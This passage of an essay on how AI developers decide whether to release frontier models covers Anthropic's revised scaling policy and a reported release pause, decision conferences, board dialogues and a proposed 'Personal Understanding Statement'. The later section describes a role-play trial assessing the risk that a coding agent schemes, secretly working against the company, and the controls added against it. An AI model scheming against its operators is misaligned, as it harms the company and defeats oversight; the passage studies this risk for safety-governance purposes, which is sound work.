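*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, contains the most detailed criticism. He argues that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, which will make it harder for AI companies and governments to trust one another, but he credits Anthropic for announcing the change in advance. He also reports that Holden Karnofsky, who pushed for the rewrite, thinks specific commitments were a mistake and aspirational goals work better. In a second post, thezvi calls the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

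Some evidence supports Karnofsky. In February, Anthropic publicly set a goal of finding ways around its biological weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) lists this goal as completed in October, almost three months early. A goal can therefore motivate work without binding anyone. But Anthropic judged its own success, and meeting a goal that staff are happy to pursue is easier than keeping a promise to give up revenue.

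The new policy still makes some conditional promises. The most important is that Anthropic will delay development and release as needed if it has, or is about to have, a model that crosses the AI research threshold, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. The delay will last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

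Anthropic's argument is a good reason to take competitors into account, since a rule that ignores them can make the world more dangerous. It is a weaker reason for this particular condition, because companies rarely have clear evidence about their rivals' unreleased models. The promise may therefore seldom apply, even when Anthropic is well ahead. Anthropic could instead have promised to delay unless it had clear evidence that a competitor was close. It also wrote that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", so it gave up the stronger promise before finding out how serious the drawbacks of keeping it would be.

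On 30 November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and moved the early training of its next model from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the six-week delay a proactive step to improve safety and said no particular risk had caused it. The company planned to move technical staff to safety work and to protect its models better against theft.

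The delay seems to have been a choice rather than the result of a written threshold. But Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written summary of a Financial Times story, claims that Anthropic had activated part of its policy earlier that month. This evidence is weak and doesn't establish that the activation was connected to the delay.

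A voluntary pause can adapt to circumstances but is hard for outsiders to check. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei said he could extend the delay if the company was "not satisfied" with its progress by January. That condition fails the clarity test, because the clairvoyant would have to ask what would satisfy the company. Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses newly trained models to research future ones. Anyone with access to the records can check whether 14 days have passed, but the wait helps only if someone uses it to look for problems.

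Amodei wrote that the setbacks had led to costly delays, but Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares jumped on the news. The jump suggests that executives may overestimate what a delay would cost them, although one day's trading in a company that had been on the stock market for only 11 days doesn't show that investors will reward caution in general.

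### Decision conferences

When several people have to agree on a release, the analyst can bring them together instead of interviewing them one by one. Phillips traces this method, the decision conference, to a misunderstanding. Cameron Peterson, a decision analyst in Washington, expected a small team from Westinghouse's elevator division, but the division's head brought about 20 managers. Peterson worked with all of them for three days while colleagues wrote up the results in the evenings. Everyone left with a copy of a report the whole group had agreed on.

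Before a conference, the client writes to each participant to explain the conference's purpose and how to prepare. During the conference, the analyst runs the discussion as facilitator and builds a model from the participants' figures where everyone can see it. The group's leader contributes to the content like everyone else. If people disagree about a figure, the facilitator enters one value and then tries the others. The group needs to settle the disagreement only if it changes which option comes out best.

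This could help the two directors who both wanted to release but whose averaged figures led to a recommendation against it. If the facilitator changes the probability from the average of 5.5% to director B's 1%, the expected loss falls from 1.51 times the benefit to 0.28 times, and the recommendation changes to release. The group would then know not to rely on the average. But it might get stuck arguing about the probability, so the facilitator should also run the calculation with each director's complete set of figures. Both sets would favour release.

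A good facilitator can also rescue a bad meeting. At one conference, the leaders of several drug development teams were fighting over a limited budget, and two of them stood shaking their fingers at each other. Phillips told the group to stop and discuss how well it was doing. Someone quietly said, "Not very well." After 10 or 15 minutes they returned to the budget and worked constructively. But each leader still had a team to fund, and people can shade their estimates even when they are calm.

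The British committee on radioactive waste used conferences and workshops to separate facts from values. Experts scored the options, and outside groups weighted the criteria. When the experts could not agree, the analysts entered the median score and kept the highest and lowest scores for later tests. Observers from the government and the nuclear industry attended open meetings and gave written feedback.

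Then the committee held a final meeting without the analysts, where it did what it called a "holistic analysis" and wrote 15 recommendations. Phillips has "no idea" how anyone could have done this, given how much information the model held. This last step was the least transparent, after more than a year of careful records. A company that uses a conference for a release should keep the model and the record open until the directors have voted.

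Organisations have used decision conferences for decades, so the method is practical. Phillips's evidence that it improves decisions comes from his own cases, which have no comparison groups. These cases show that groups can reach agreement and act on it, but a group can also agree on a probability that is much too low.

### A dialogue between a board and a project team

Directors may be unable to spend three days together. *Decision Analysis for the Professional*, by McNamee and Celona, describes a structured dialogue that spreads the work over several shorter meetings. A decision board consists of the people who can commit the resources, and a project team does the detailed work. The two groups meet at fixed points to agree on the problem, then the options, then what the analysis implies, and finally a plan.

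The aim is to avoid giving the board a finished recommendation that answers the wrong question. The British manufacturer with the dangerous product had similar trouble with its board before Phillips arrived. At the invented company, directors could ask at the first meeting why every customer has to get access on the same day. Vetted release could then be added as an option at the second meeting, before anyone had spent a month testing for the other two.

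The dialogue also makes it easier to hide the threshold from the head of security testing, because the directors can state their trade-offs at the second meeting while the project team asks him privately for his estimate.

Like decision conferences, this method comes from consulting practice, and satisfied clients are weaker evidence than a controlled comparison. It also needs time between meetings, so a developer that releases a new model every couple of months would have to start the dialogue before it finished testing.

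### Writing down what one does not understand

All these procedures produce documents, and someone can sign a document without understanding it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, think this is becoming more likely as companies hurry and AI models write more of the material. They propose that the decision-maker write a Personal Understanding Statement, in which she claims to understand enough to make this particular decision and gives evidence.

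The statement covers four subjects: the argument that the system is safe, the system and its surroundings, the purpose of the decision and the consequences if it is wrong, and why she is making this decision instead of a different one. For each subject, she should be able to trace the reasoning, explain it in her own words, predict what would happen if something changed, challenge the argument, and work out how to revise it. She doesn't have to understand every detail herself, but where she relies on someone else, she has to explain why that person's understanding deserves her trust.

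She also keeps a register of what she doesn't understand. For each entry, she notes how well she grasps it and whether her decision depends on it. The invented company's register might begin like this:

| Item | How well she understands it | Does her choice depend on it? | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the monitoring software works internally | Only what it is for | No, only on how well it performs | Records the gap and moves on |
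| How much of the danger vetting removes | Partly | Yes, since below 60% no release is better than vetted release | Finds out, relies on someone with good reasons, or does not decide yet |

This is the most useful part of the proposal. A busy executive can remain ignorant of most things, but she must identify the gaps in her knowledge that could change her choice. She can't list gaps she hasn't noticed, so a search for missed issues is still necessary.

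Barrett and colleagues also want the decision-maker to record any unease she feels and look for its cause. For a dangerous release, this seems safer than Phillips's practice of treating the end of unease as a sign that the model is good enough.

Four people with backgrounds including safety engineering and philosophy spent 12 weeks trying out the method on an imaginary company, RobotCorp, whose robots share workspaces with people. Its chief executive wanted an AI coding agent to write software for the robots. Some of the team played safety experts and others played the decision-maker. They looked at the danger that the agent might scheme, meaning secretly work against the company.

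The team started from a published argument by Google DeepMind that its model could not cause severe harm by scheming. The argument fit poorly because it covered use inside Google, under Google's own oversight, and the team took "severe" to mean more than $1 billion of damage, while RobotCorp wanted to keep damage below $10 million. The team first narrowed the proposal to a coding agent for product developers and added controls. It then replaced the decision about whether to deploy with a smaller one about whether to invest in better controls and more evidence. Going back to the frame led to a more sensible decision, as it did when the invented company's chief executive thought of vetted release.

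When they wrote the statements, team members also had to admit gaps in their understanding, even though they had worked on the safety argument themselves. That is encouraging, but it comes from one role-playing trial of how to prepare the statements. The team included no real executive and faced no real deadline, and one of the people supporting it had developed the method. The researchers also designed tests of a decision-maker's understanding but have not yet tried them on anyone, so the statement is still a proposal.

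Barrett and colleagues' approach may also be difficult to use in a large company. A chief executive may rely on the head of technology, who relies on the head of research, who relies on the safety engineers. Barrett and colleagues don't settle how she could show that this chain deserves her trust. At NASA, managers continued to trust their own figures even though the engineers below them thought the danger was far greater.

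The decision-maker doesn't have to give a probability in the statement either. Someone can explain a safety argument fluently and still be badly overconfident about its conclusion, so the analyst would also need to ask seed questions. The analyst could also give the decision-maker a plausible argument for release that contains a deliberate flaw, and see whether she finds it. This is one of the proposed tests, and it would take little effort to add.
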